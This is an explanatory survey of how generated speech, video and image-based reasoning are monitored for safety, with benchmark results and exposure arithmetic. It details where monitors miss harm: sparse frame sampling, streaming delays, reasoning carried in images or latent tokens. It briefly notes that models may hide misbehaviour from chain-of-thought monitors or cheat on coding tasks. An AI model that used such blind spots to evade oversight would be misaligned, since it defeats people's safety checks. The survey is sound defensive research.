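A monitor's accuracy can suffer even when speech recognition makes very few mistakes. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) started with 100 safe spoken conversations and made 24,000 variants, each with one unsafe turn. The unsafe turns covered eight categories and five levels of severity. AI models then gave each conversation a safety score between 0 and 1.

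Ivry and Watanabe measured a judge's sensitivity by how far its average score fell when they added an unsafe turn, and reported the fall at the severity level where it was smallest. A text-only Llama model's sensitivity was 0.457 with perfect transcripts and 0.282 with transcripts from the speech recogniser Whisper-Large, even though Whisper got fewer than 2% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong.

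One explanation is that the harm often depends on a few words, so a single error can remove it from the transcript. But the judge did no worse, scoring 0.288, on transcripts from a smaller version of Whisper that made more than twice as many mistakes. The number of errors therefore matters less than which words they affect and whether the transcript preserves the conversation's structure. A provider should test its text monitor on the kind of transcripts the monitor will receive.

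Listening to the recording didn't solve the problem. The best of the three audio models in the main comparison scored 0.280, about the same as Llama with imperfect transcripts. Adding sound to the transcript helped some models and made others less reliable. The test favours text, because a language model wrote the unsafe turns and software then read them aloud, so most of the harm was in the words.

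### Where to divide streamed speech

Text monitors can check a streamed answer at the end of each sentence. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds each sentence back until a guard model has checked it, while the chatbot writes the next one. Each check takes about 36 milliseconds, usually less time than the chatbot takes to write another sentence, so the user barely notices the delay. Across five text benchmarks, it caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones.

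SentGuard finds sentences by their punctuation, which audio doesn't have. Speakers pause mid-sentence and run sentences together, and a scream may not belong to any sentence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that extending their method to audio would require new ways to divide and label the material.

With a model such as Qwen3-Omni, which writes its words before speaking them, a provider can still check the text sentence by sentence. To check the voice or tone, a monitor can examine short, overlapping stretches of sound at regular intervals. The longest possible exposure window is then

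E = max(0, d + h + p − B)

where d is how much of the harmful sound the monitor needs to recognise it, h is the time between checks, p is the processing time, and B is how long the system holds sound back before playing it. Suppose a monitor needs 1.5 seconds of a voice to recognise it, checks every 0.5 seconds and takes 0.3 seconds to process each check. Without any delay, the user could hear up to 2.3 seconds of an unauthorised voice. Holding the sound back for one second would reduce that to 1.3 seconds, but it would also make every reply start a second later.

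Shorter stretches of audio reduce d only if the monitor can still judge them correctly. Half a second may be enough to recognise a gunshot but not to tell whether a voice is threatening or merely excited. A provider may therefore need to use different lengths for different harms.

A model that generates speech faster than the speech is played can build up a buffer without a long initial delay, but the start of a reply would get the least protection. A full-duplex model can generate less speech in advance, since it may have to change its answer when the user interrupts.

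Another approach is to forecast harm. The text monitor in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reads an unfinished answer and estimates how harmful its likely continuations are. Its developers don't have to mark the exact point where each training example becomes unsafe, which would be particularly difficult for sound. Forecasting might work for a voice that gradually becomes more threatening, but it would be less useful for a sudden scream, which gives little warning.

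### Tone and emotional manipulation

To monitor tone, a model must detect how something sounds and factor that into its verdict. Current models often fail at the second step. In *VoxSafeBench* (2026), speech models could detect that they were talking to a child, that someone was slurring their words or that another person was present, but their answers didn't take this into account.

In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested whether AI judges take tone into account. They recorded the same words with two different emotions and wrote a suitable reply to each. The judge heard one recording and chose between the replies, so a judge that used only the words would be right about half the time.

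On single remarks, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, chose correctly 65.3% of the time, even when told to pay attention to emotion. The median for people was 63%. In longer conversations, the task was to work out why the user became frustrated at a particular point. People were right about 90% of the time, but no model exceeded 55%.

Gemini 3 Pro did much better, reaching 91.0%, when it was given both recordings of the same remark and had to match them to the replies, so it could evidently distinguish the two tones. But a monitor of a live conversation gets only one version, so this score is weak evidence of how well the model would do there. Miller and colleagues also found cases where the model identified the emotion correctly, and chose the right reply when told the emotion, but failed when it had to do both together.

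They warn that voice assistants that respond better to tone could also become better at emotional manipulation. Their experiment doesn't test a monitor for manipulation, which would be harder. The same warm voice could comfort a bereaved user or pressure a lonely one into keeping a paid subscription.

A conversation may also influence someone gradually, even if it contains no single remark that a monitor should block. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people discuss feminism aloud with an AI model. In two versions the researchers told the model to argue for one side, and in a third they didn't give it a side. Even the third version shifted people's opinions in favour of feminism. All three versions used speech, so the experiment can't show whether the voice added to the effect of the arguments. To test that, researchers would have to give other participants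 the same conversation as text or in a flat voice.

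## How is generated video checked, including video streamed as it is made?

A video monitor faces the same problems as image and audio monitors, and it also has to follow the order of events. A clip of a man pulling a child out of a swimming pool, played backwards, shows him pushing the child in. Sound can change the meaning of a scene just as much. A woman stirring a jug of lemonade looks harmless until a voice says she has poisoned it for her husband.

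Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, measured how much the order of frames matters. They took 61 generated clips that had passed a frame-by-frame check but that an AI judge had rated harmful as a whole. They asked 110 people to rate the clips, showing each person only one form. People would have blocked 70.6% of the clips in their original order, 16.0% with the frames shuffled and 9.8% as a single frame. For harmless clips, the figure was about 5% in every form. The researchers chose clips that frame checks miss, so these percentages don't show how common such clips are.

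A typical frame checker scores each frame and blocks the clip if the highest score passes a threshold. That score is the same whatever order the frames are in, so the checker can't tell the rescue from the push. Checking more frames doesn't fix this, but it can catch a harmful frame that the checker would otherwise skip. Cao and colleagues looked at 107 harmful clips that had passed when only 8 of their 97 frames were checked. Checking all 97 caught 35 of them. In the remaining 72, no single frame scored above the threshold.

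### The arithmetic of sampling

A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second has 240 frames, so checking all of them takes 240 times as much work as checking one picture. Providers can reduce the cost by sampling. Suppose a monitor checks one frame every h seconds, and a harmful event lasts L seconds and is equally likely to start at any moment. The chance that no checked frame falls within the event is

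P(miss) = max(0, 1 − L/h)

A monitor that checks one frame per second misses a half-second event 50% of the time. At two frames per second, at least one checked frame falls within such an event, but the monitor still misses a flash lasting a tenth of a second 80% of the time. The monitor must also recognise the harm in the frame it checks.

Some proposals call for far less sampling. *SANA-Streaming* (2026), which describes a real-time video editor, suggests checking frames from the beginning, middle and end of each video, with optional OCR. Checking three frames of a ten-second clip would catch a half-second event at most about 16% of the time.

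Checking more frames also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a classifier flags one acceptable frame in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, it will block about 1% of acceptable ten-second clips when it checks ten frames and 21% when it checks all 240. Neighbouring frames look alike, so mistakes tend to cluster and the real increase would be smaller. A provider would still need a higher threshold for flagging each frame.

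### Checking a finished video

OpenAI's Sora 2, released in September 2025, generated video with matching sound. Classifiers checked the request before generation. After generation, safety models checked frames from the video, a transcript of its audio and a written description of the scene, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). These models included classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a multimodal reasoning model trained on OpenAI's content policies.

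A scene description can record who pushed whom, which separate frames may not show. However, OpenAI doesn't say how the system produced the descriptions or how many frames it checked. The transcript would have had the same gaps as transcripts used to monitor speech.

To test these checks, OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the model that didn't refuse requests, then applied the safeguards to the resulting videos. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the share of acceptable content that passed.

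| Category | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content, real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

These results are more informative than OpenAI's later tests of ChatGPT Images, which don't include a false-positive rate. If 1% of outputs broke the relevant rule, about 16% of the self-harm flags would be correct, compared with 52% for extremism and hate. The acceptable videos in the test were probably harder to judge than ordinary ones, so a larger share of flags may have been correct in real use. The table leaves out wrongdoing, even though red teamers tested it and it was the weakest category for ChatGPT Images 2.5.

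Sora 2 also partly addressed the problem of consent. At launch it blocked videos of real people except users who had opted in through a feature called cameo, so the system could check for a recorded permission.

OpenAI closed the Sora website and app on 26 April 2026 and said developer access would end on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. It named no direct successor. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reported that the Sora research team is still working on simulating the physical world, which OpenAI hopes will advance robotics. Competitors have taken Sora's place, and 沈 (2026), in *Sora离场，阿里补位*, names Alibaba's Wan 3.0, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, Kling and Google's Veo. Sora may return under another company. In October, OpenAI was negotiating to let a film startup adapt the model, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活*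 (2026), but the terms were not settled.

### Stopping a live stream

Sora 2's system could check the whole video before anyone watched it. A real-time generator shows each moment as soon as it is ready, which lets the user steer the scene but leaves no time for a complete check. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes the system that the video company Runway built for its forthcoming real-time models.

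The system first runs a fast check on the user's inputs. Once the stream starts, it sends frames to a classifier called CoPE-B and halts the stream if the classifier finds a violation. CoPE-B has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them for each pass, which keeps the average review under half a second. Before the user can download or share the video, the system checks it as a whole, since a frame may be acceptable alone but not in context. The user has already watched the stream by then, but this final check can stop the video from spreading.

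In Runway's tests, the input check blocked the most problematic content. Borderline requests sometimes got through and produced glimpses of prohibited content, such as nudity, before the stream stopped. Runway doesn't report how often this happened, or the monitor's recall and false-positive rate. It also doesn't mention any check on sound.

McDowell gives the exposure as less than a second in one sentence and less than half a second in another. The true figure depends on how often the system checks a frame, which Runway doesn't state. If the system can recognise the violation from one frame and doesn't hold any video back, the exposure lasts between p and h + p, where p is the review time and h is again the time between checks. The table assumes that p is half a second.

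| Time between checks | Average exposure | Longest exposure | Checks per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.55 s | 0.6 s | 600 |
| 0.5 s | 0.75 s | 1.0 s | 120 |
| 1 s | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 60 |
| 2 s | 1.5 s | 2.5 s | 30 |

To keep exposure under half a second, the review itself must take less than half a second, no matter how often the system checks. Each time the classifier misses a violating frame, exposure grows by another checking interval. If the review takes half a second, a half-second event will always end before the stream stops, so stopping the stream protects the user only from later content.

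The harm from a brief exposure depends on the content. A glimpse of nudity does little damage to an adult who asked for a beach scene. Half a second of gore can distress a child, and a single intimate frame of a real person is already abusive, and the user can capture and share it. One frame can also hold a full page of dangerous instructions. But a spoken lesson or a piece of propaganda usually needs much longer to work, so stopping it after one second prevents most of the harm.

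### Requests that combine several media

Runway relies on its input check to stop the worst content, but inputs are harder to check when users can submit pictures, audio recordings and video clips along with text. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 11,024 harmful requests for video with sound, covering all 11 ways of combining two or more of these four media. In 1,450 of the requests, each part is harmless alone but the combination is harmful.

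The researchers tested guard models on the requests, not on the finished videos. Guards that handle only some types of media skipped requests they couldn't process, and the researchers counted the skipped requests as misses. The last column, calculated from the published counts, excludes them.

| Guard | Media it reads | Recall, all requests | Recall, requests it processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | Text | 32.1% | 52.8% |
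| Qwen3Guard | Text | 35.5% | 58.5% |
| Nemotron-Guard | Text, images | 33.9% | 38.4% |
| Shieldstral | Text, images | 40.1% | 45.4% |
| SingGuard | Text, images | 59.6% | 67.5% |
| SafeWatch | Video, with any text | 9.7% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | All four | 61.4% | 61.4% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | All four | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| PerceptGuard | All four | 86.1% | 86.1% |

Much of the text guards' poor performance comes from requests that contain no text. On requests that do contain text, Qwen3Guard did almost as well as Qwen3-Omni, which received every part of every request. A guard that accepts all four media therefore may not be able to combine them. When the researchers kept one harmful part fixed and increased the number of harmless parts from one to three, GuardReasoner-Omni's recall fell from 73% to 56%.

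PerceptGuard, the researchers' own guard, learns how the risk of a whole request should relate to the risks of its parts. When harmless parts combine into a harmful request, training adds the penalty

max(0, 0.2 + max(rᵢ) − r)

where rᵢ is the risk score for each part and r is the score for the whole. The penalty disappears once the whole scores at least 0.2 higher than its riskiest part. Other penalties stop harmless additions from hiding a harmful part, and stop the score from rising when a combination is safe. Together these rules raised recall from 71.4% to 76.2%. Training on written explanations raised it to 82.2%, and labels for how a request expresses its aim brought it to 86.1%.

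PerceptGuard wrongly flagged 8.6% of 550 harmless mixed requests, compared with 24.0% for GuardReasoner-Omni. On 428 harmless pairs of text and pictures chosen because one part might look unsafe, it wrongly flagged 42.5%, and the other guards did worse. Its training data included 836 examples of the same kinds of disguised request as the benchmark, though with different scenarios, so its recall could be lower on kinds of disguise it wasn't trained on.

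The benchmark also suggests that AI checks on finished videos can miss many harmful ones. Three experts reviewed 32,592 videos that four generators had made from the requests, and judged 75.6% of them harmful. A majority vote of three AI models flagged only 49.0%. Even if every flag was correct, the models found no more than 65% of the harmful videos. Jiang and colleagues observed that the models missed harm that arose from sound and picture together, as well as harmful writing and symbols in the frames. The experts knew what scene each request was meant to produce, which would have made the harm easier to recognise. A provider's monitor could get similar help by reading the request alongside the video.

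### Delaying or interrupting

A provider can check video as it streams and delay only the suspicious parts. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested such a system in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*. The generator makes video in chunks of about three-quarters of a second. Before it turns a chunk into pixels, a small classifier reads the generator's activations, which takes 1.8 milliseconds. If the classifier's score is high, the system holds the chunk while a video language model examines its frames in order, which takes about a third of a second. The system then releases the chunk or stops the stream.

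The researchers compared methods on 599 five-second streams of up to 81 frames each, 374 of them from unsafe prompts. They measured exposure as the average number of harmful frames shown in a stream from an unsafe prompt.

| Method | Harmful frames shown | Frames checked per harmless stream | Harmless streams interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 46.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Image classifier, 2 frames per second | 12.10 | 11.0 | 0.9% |
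| Image classifier, 16 frames per second | 9.36 | 80.3 | 1.3% |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 80.1 | 1.8% |
| Video model on suspicious chunks | 2.35 | 5.3 | 0.4% |

Checking eight times as many separate frames reduced viewers' exposure to harmful frames by less than a quarter, while a model that read the same frames as a clip removed nearly all of it. The selective system was almost as effective and did a fifteenth as much checking on harmless streams. A similar amount of checking on randomly chosen chunks let 37.20 harmful frames reach viewers, so the small classifier's selections were clearly better than random ones.

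The video model also helped to label the harmful chunks, so the results favour methods that use it. But the pattern held on 70 streams that people labelled, where exposure was 48.6 frames without a monitor, 3.1 with the selective system and 1.2 with the video model run on every chunk.

The selective system did less well when requests didn't name any harm. On 509 such requests, it left 3.26 harmful frames per stream, against 2.08 for the image classifier at two frames per second. A prompt check can't prevent harm that the generator adds without being asked. Some of the 509 requests were entirely innocent but concerned risky subjects, and 23.8% of the resulting streams were still automatically labelled as containing harm.

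If a user only wants the finished clip, it is better to check the whole video before delivering it. In this experiment, generating five seconds of video took 13.1 seconds and running the video model on every chunk took 1.85 seconds, so the check would add about 14% to the wait. It would also keep the user from seeing any violations it catches.

Someone steering a live scene would notice the delay more. If Runway's system checked a frame every half second and took half a second to review it, holding the stream back by one second would keep the user from seeing anything the system recognised from a single frame. The result of every user instruction would then take an extra second to appear. Delaying only suspicious chunks avoids most of that delay, adding an average of 0.14 seconds to a harmless stream in Cao and colleagues' test. Interrupting the stream without delaying it is reasonable when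 a glimpse does little harm, and GPT-Live takes a similar approach to speech. Interruption alone is a poor choice for edits of real people's photographs, because one frame may be enough to hurt someone.

Even a careful check of each chunk can miss an event that unfolds over several of them. The selective system did worst on harmful sequences of actions, where it left 3.89 harmful frames per stream, compared with 0.32 for pornography that appeared from the start. A live service therefore also needs to check the whole recording before anyone can download it.

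## Can chain-of-thought monitoring work when a model reasons in images?

A user's request and a model's output don't always show why the model did something. Suppose an AI agent with access to a company's bank account submits a payment for an invoice. The payment looks routine, but the model wrote in its reasoning that it was sending the money because a website told it to. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can flag the payment before it goes through. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar remark as an example of what models write when they fall for hidden instructions.

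A chain-of-thought monitor can check only reasoning it can read. Some newer models do part of their reasoning in images, or in internal numerical representations of images, and a monitor that takes only text receives neither.

### Why models write their reasoning down

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's reasoning might appear in its text. The model may need to write out its reasoning to do the task, or it may merely tend to. Monitoring is more reliable when the model needs to write, because a model could lose a tendency in later training or suppress it when it detects monitoring.

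Models have to write out long reasoning because of the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. To produce a token, a transformer passes information through a fixed stack of layers, only from earlier layers to later ones. To build on a conclusion it reaches in the last layer, the model has to write a token and take that token in again at the first layer. As a rough guide, suppose each step of reasoning takes one layer. A model with L layers can then take at most L steps in a row without writing anything, and up to n × L steps if it writes n tokens. With 80 layers, 500 tokens of reasoning raise the limit from 80 steps to 40,000.

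This argument shows only that long reasoning must pass through the tokens. People can usually understand those tokens because models learn to write from human language, but Korbak and colleagues warn that this could change. Developers usually reward reasoning models for their final answers, and with enough of this training the reasoning may drift from ordinary English. If developers instead reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave out signs of misbehavior.

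OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In some, the researchers changed the task, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the change had affected the answer. In others, the monitor had to work out which steps a model had used to solve a maths problem, or whether a model had cheated on a coding task. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. But monitorability was very low in one test of sycophancy, in which a model changes its judgement to please the user.

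OpenAI also found that two large training runs had not materially reduced monitorability. Newer models give more reason for concern. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models do more within a single pass, fewer tasks require them to write out their reasoning.

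The tasks that OpenAI describes are mostly questions, maths and coding, so the results don't show how well the method works for models that draw. For those models, it helps to consider the two conditions for monitorability separately, because reasoning can be readable without affecting the result, or can determine the result in a form that the monitor can't read.

### Planning a picture in words

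Suppose a user asks for an image of a resident's parking permit for a particular street. An image classifier can't tell whether the picture is meant as a film prop or a forgery, because both would look the same. But a model that reasons in text before it calls an image generator may write that the user wants to avoid paying and that the permit must fool a traffic warden. A monitor can identify the picture's purpose from that text.

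The written reasoning won't include every detail of the picture. It may call for an official-looking crest without specifying which one, so that detail is settled only when the generator draws it. If the generator is a separate model that receives only a prompt, the rest of the reasoning can't affect the picture, though it can still reveal intent. If one model both reasons and draws, all its reasoning can influence the picture.

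Chain-of-thought monitoring should help most with images that the model has to plan. A model needs to plan a technical infographic that it researches and lays out, but it can draw a nude portrait without planning. Monitoring is therefore likely to be most useful for images that convey dangerous information, where image classifiers are weakest. The exception is a procedure that the model knows well enough to draw without reasoning first.

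A provider would still need to check the picture, partly because the image generator determines some of what the picture shows after the text ends. A diffusion generator that takes 50 steps runs its network at least 50 times in a row, each time starting from the previous result, so it can carry out a long series of computations without producing any text.

In *VBVR-Pro*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in image and video models they had trained on visual puzzles. They decoded the unfinished pictures at different steps. In a maze, early steps showed several possible routes and later steps showed only one. In a puzzle about a sequence of colours, a video model's answer was purple at first, began to change at step 6 of 30 and ended as the correct pink. These selected examples show that a generator can change its answer partway through, when there is no text left to monitor,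 but they don't show how often models work this way.

### Written reasoning about an uploaded picture

Even when a model reasons only in words, a monitor may need to see an image to understand the reasoning. *GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user uploads a photograph of a locked electrical distribution box. The model's reasoning explains how to get past the lock, but its final answer recommends calling a professional. A monitor that reads only the question and answer may approve this exchange, and one that reads the reasoning without the photograph can't reliably tell what the lock protects.

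GuardTrace-VL evaluates the uploaded picture, the question, the reasoning and the answer together. To train it, Xiang and colleagues had three AI models label thousands of reasoning traces as safe, potentially harmful or harmful. It first learned from 4,625 traces on which all three models agreed. It then learned from 4,950 on which two agreed, by comparing the majority's analysis with the minority's. The last round used about 1,000 difficult cases, including 287 on which all three models disagreed and human experts chose the label.

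On 2,000 test traces, GuardTrace-VL had an average F1 score of 93.1%, compared with 88.9% for GPT-5 and 79.6% for Llama Guard 4, the best of the other dedicated guards. It has only 3 billion parameters, so it would take little compute to run. About 54% of the test traces were harmful or potentially harmful, and its F1 would be lower on ordinary traffic, where such traces are rarer. The comparison also puts the other dedicated guards at a disadvantage, because they were trained to judge requests and answers, not reasoning.

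Xiang and colleagues also gave text-only guards a caption in place of each picture. On a set of adversarial requests, the best of these guards scored 88.9%, against 92.4% for GuardTrace-VL. Xiang and colleagues conclude that captions can't convey all the important visual cues. They are probably right, but the two scores come from different guards as well as different inputs. Giving GuardTrace-VL the same captions would show how much of the 3.5-point gap comes from the pictures.

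They suggest that developers could also use the guard during training to give a model feedback on its reasoning. This is risky because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, a model that loses reward for harmful reasoning might stop writing it down but still act on it. A provider can block harmful traces after training without creating that incentive.

GuardTrace-VL covers pictures that users supply. Its training data contains no traces in which the model draws pictures of its own as it reasons.

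### Reasoning with intermediate images

Many models can crop or enlarge an uploaded picture while they work on a question. Chern and colleagues trained a model to generate new pictures as steps in its reasoning. Given a prompt with several objects, the model can draw each object separately and then combine them. It can also draw a first attempt, write a critique of it and draw an improved version. Their best result was on prompts with several objects, where the score rose from 38% to 57%.

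A text monitor can read the written criticism, but that is a small part of the reasoning. At 1,024 tokens per picture, a model that writes 300 tokens of text and draws three intermediate images produces only about 9% of its reasoning tokens as text. The images also give the model another way to carry information from its last layer back to its first, so long reasoning no longer has to pass through words.

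Xu and colleagues measured how much the text and the images each matter. They trained an open model called SenseNova-U1 to solve visual puzzles in alternating text and images. Their suite has 300 kinds of puzzle, including mazes, rotating blocks and Sudoku, and each kind used for testing has its own rules for scoring the result from 0 to 1. While the trained model was solving a puzzle, they altered either the text or the image it had just produced, then let it continue.

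| Change to the intermediate steps | Average score | Fall from the unaltered score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.638 | – |
| Text removed | 0.533 | 16% |
| Text contradicted | 0.530 | 17% |
| Image covered in noise | 0.190 | 70% |
| Image removed | 0.099 | 84% |

The contradicted text is the most worrying case for a text monitor. When the researchers changed words such as "left" to "right", the score fell about as much as when they deleted the text entirely. The model had evidently relied mainly on the images and largely ignored the false directions, so a monitor that read only the text would have predicted the wrong move.

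Removing an image may exaggerate how much a model needs it, because a model that has always had one may fail simply from unfamiliarity. A separate experiment avoids this problem by changing the training data. A version of SenseNova-U1 trained with the full text but only one image per puzzle scored 0.527, 17% lower than the full version. A version trained with several images and meaningless placeholder text scored 0.629, only 1% lower. Images mattered more than text, but the model kept most of its score with only one image per puzzle. For a second model, ThinkMorph, the full version scored 0.373, the single-image version 0.349 and the placeholder version 0.374.

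Xu and colleagues also chose puzzles that depend on shapes, positions and movement, which favours images. The text was unlikely to matter much, because a program worked out each solution before another AI model described the steps in words for the training data. A model that plans a forged permit or a chemistry diagram might depend far more on what it writes. A provider therefore can't infer from these figures how much a text monitor would miss in general, but they do show that it can miss most of what determines the result.

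A provider also cannot assume that a model's reasoning is in its text just because it could be. Chern and colleagues point out that words or code can fully describe a maze and every move through it. Mazes are among the puzzles in VBVR-Pro, and a model trained to solve them with pictures may still rely on the pictures.

### Whether a monitor can read the images

People can easily inspect intermediate images, unlike a model's activations. For example, a line drawn through a maze shows the intended route. A provider could run its existing image monitor on every intermediate image, which might reveal an explicit draft that the model later covered up. The user may never see the draft, so it need not count as a violation, but it could justify a closer check of the final picture.

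Automated monitors have more trouble with fine details. Xu and colleagues asked several AI judges to score videos of attempted puzzle solutions, and compared the scores with human raters' preferences. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual human vote 54% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 52%. The best agreement anyone could expect was 77%, because people disagree with each other. In one case, a model had changed the sizes and colours of circles that it should have left alone, yet AI judges scored the result as high as 0.93. When the researchers reran six AI judges on the same videos, the scores changed in 55% to 93% of cases, though usually not by much.

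The rule-based scorers agreed with people more than 60% of the time and always gave the same answer the same score. But they check each answer against a known solution, which a monitor in real use doesn't have. The AI judges' task was unusually exacting, and a model that misses a slightly wrong circle may still detect a weapon. The results suggest that a monitor could recognise what an intermediate image shows more reliably than it could follow the reasoning from one image to the next.

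### Building a picture in readable steps

Developers can make the steps easier to follow. In Chain-of-Image Generation, a system by Kim and colleagues, a language model first divides a prompt into simple instructions. An image generator draws a rough version with a placeholder for each object, then edits it one instruction at a time. A monitor can read all the instructions before any drawing begins and compare each new image with the instruction that produced it.

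Kim and colleagues define both conditions for monitorability in visual terms. A step is readable if it introduces one visual idea, so that an observer can tell its purpose by looking at the image. It is causally relevant if its effect lasts until the final picture.

To test readability, the researchers had an AI model judge whether the requested feature was present before and after the relevant step. The score rose from 13 to 89 out of 100 for colours, from 9 to 75 for textures and from 60 to 81 for shapes. Shapes started higher because the placeholders already had roughly the right outline. To test causal relevance, the researchers changed the colour in one instruction. The score for the new colour rose from about 1 to 85 immediately after the altered step, and was 90 in the final picture.

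These results are good for requested features, but they provide little evidence about unrequested ones, which matter more to a safety monitor. If the generator added a real council's crest when told to colour the permit blue, the permit would still pass both tests. A stricter test would compare each image with the one before it and look for any change that doesn't follow from the instruction.

The generator is also no easier to observe within a single step, but the system divides one long unobserved process into several shorter ones, which gives a monitor more chances to intervene. In one example, the rough layout contained five trucks instead of four, and an extra instruction to delete one truck fixed the error. A monitor could remove an unwanted crest in the same way.

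Each step requires the generator to produce or edit an image, so a picture built in eight steps takes about eight generator runs instead of one. The effect on quality is mixed. On GenEval, a test of fairly simple scenes, the system scored 94.8, while the same generator working in one step scored 89.9. On ConceptMix, where prompts combine more features, the system scored 82.9 and the one-step generator scored 86.4. A provider might accept the extra runs for high-risk subjects but probably not for billions of ordinary pictures.

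A monitor also has to judge the plan as a whole. Instructions to draw a blue rectangle, add a street name and add an expiry date are each harmless, but together they could produce a forged permit.

### Latent visual tokens

Some models reason about images without drawing anything. At certain points they stop writing text and feed the activations of their last layer back in as the next input, typically 6 to 12 times before returning to text. The resulting vectors are called latent visual tokens, and the models' developers intend them to work like a mental picture.

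During training, the developers supply a helper image for each question, such as a close-up of the relevant part of a photograph, and convert it into target vectors. The model learns to reduce

loss = text error + γ · latent error

where the text error measures how badly it predicts the written answer, the latent error is the average distance between its latent tokens and the targets, and γ sets the balance between them. In a later stage, developers usually drop the latent error and train the model on its answers alone.

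Latent tokens fail the readability condition completely because the model never turns them into words or pixels. They also provide another way for information to pass from the model's last layer back to its first. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that models reasoning this way might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. How much that matters for monitoring depends on whether the tokens affect the result.

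In current models, latent tokens barely affect the answer. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) replaced the latent tokens in four such models with uninformative ones. The table shows the models' accuracy on BLINK, a test of visual perception.

| Model | Own latent tokens | Random noise instead | Latent tokens skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 63% | 62% | 60% |
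| LVR | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| LanteRn | 65% | 67% | 65% |
| Monet | 63% | 61% | 60% |

LVR did better with noise than with its own tokens. On both this test and another, at least one uninformative replacement kept each model's accuracy within two percentage points of the original. Other replacements did more damage, but one harmless replacement is enough to show that a model didn't need its own tokens to do as well as it did.

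Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, gave Monet identical latent tokens for every question. Its accuracy rose by 0.5 points on one benchmark and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two others. Monet's own tokens also hardly varied between questions. When the researchers asked it new questions about the same parts of the pictures and supplied only the latent tokens, it did worse than models that guessed from the wording alone.

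Latent tokens that carry more information might have more influence on a model's answers. Guo, Chen and colleagues (*Beyond Visual Memory*, 2026) tested this by building a model whose tokens vary much more with the picture. It was more accurate than the other latent models they compared, but replacing the contents of its tokens still made little difference. Across this model, ILVR and Monet, doing so changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points.

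The gains seem to come largely from the markers that open and close the latent passage. Guo and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered correctly only with latent tokens. When they removed the tokens but kept the two markers, the model still answered 78% to 100% of these questions correctly in most settings of their own model and ILVR. The markers may lead the model to focus on a smaller part of the picture.

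These findings are reassuring about present methods, because if noise can replace the latent tokens without changing the accuracy, a monitor that can't read them is probably not missing the reasoning behind the answers. That reasoning may still be absent from the written text, since the model may do it inside its ordinary forward passes. Developers also have little reason to prefer latent tokens at the moment. When Li and colleagues converted Monet's training images into written descriptions and trained a model on those instead, it beat Monet by 4.0% on one benchmark and 4.9% on another.

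### Why better training could change this

Viveiros and colleagues trace much of the problem to the helper images. Most were close-ups of pictures the model already had, so it could ignore the latent tokens and look at the original. To test more useful helpers, they trained LanteRn on 4,000 puzzles with Tetris-like shapes. Each puzzle shows a shape before and after a rotation, and the model has to choose which of four options shows another shape after the same rotation. The helper image shows the rotation. They then tested the model on 400 puzzles with different latent tokens.

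| Latent tokens supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Made from the correct helper image | 86% |
| The model's own | 33% |
| Made from an unrelated helper image | 30% |
| Random noise | 26% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The model solved most of the puzzles when given ideal latent tokens, but did little better than guessing when given noise. It had therefore learned to rely on latent tokens but not to produce good ones. If developers find a way to make a model produce good ones, it could do essential reasoning in a form that nobody can view. The experiment tested one small model on one kind of puzzle, so it shows only that the danger is possible.

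Results from Guo and colleagues' model suggest that more varied tokens aren't enough on their own. But their benchmark questions are mostly about details of a picture that the model can still access, so it has little need for a mental image. The two studies are compatible if models learn to use latent tokens only when the tokens supply something the original picture doesn't.

A developer can repeat the replacement test on every new model. A growing loss of accuracy would be a warning that the latent tokens had begun to matter. The developer should also check whether individual answers change, because a model can get different questions right and still have the same overall accuracy. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers weigh monitorability when deciding whether to adopt a new architecture, and explain the decision in the system card if they release the model.

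### Translating activations into text

If a model comes to rely on reasoning that it never writes or draws, a monitor would have to work from its activations. The probes in Anthropic's constitutional classifiers already do this, but they detect only what they were trained to detect, such as an exchange about a chemical weapon. Translating the activations into words could reveal a problem that nobody had thought to train a probe for.

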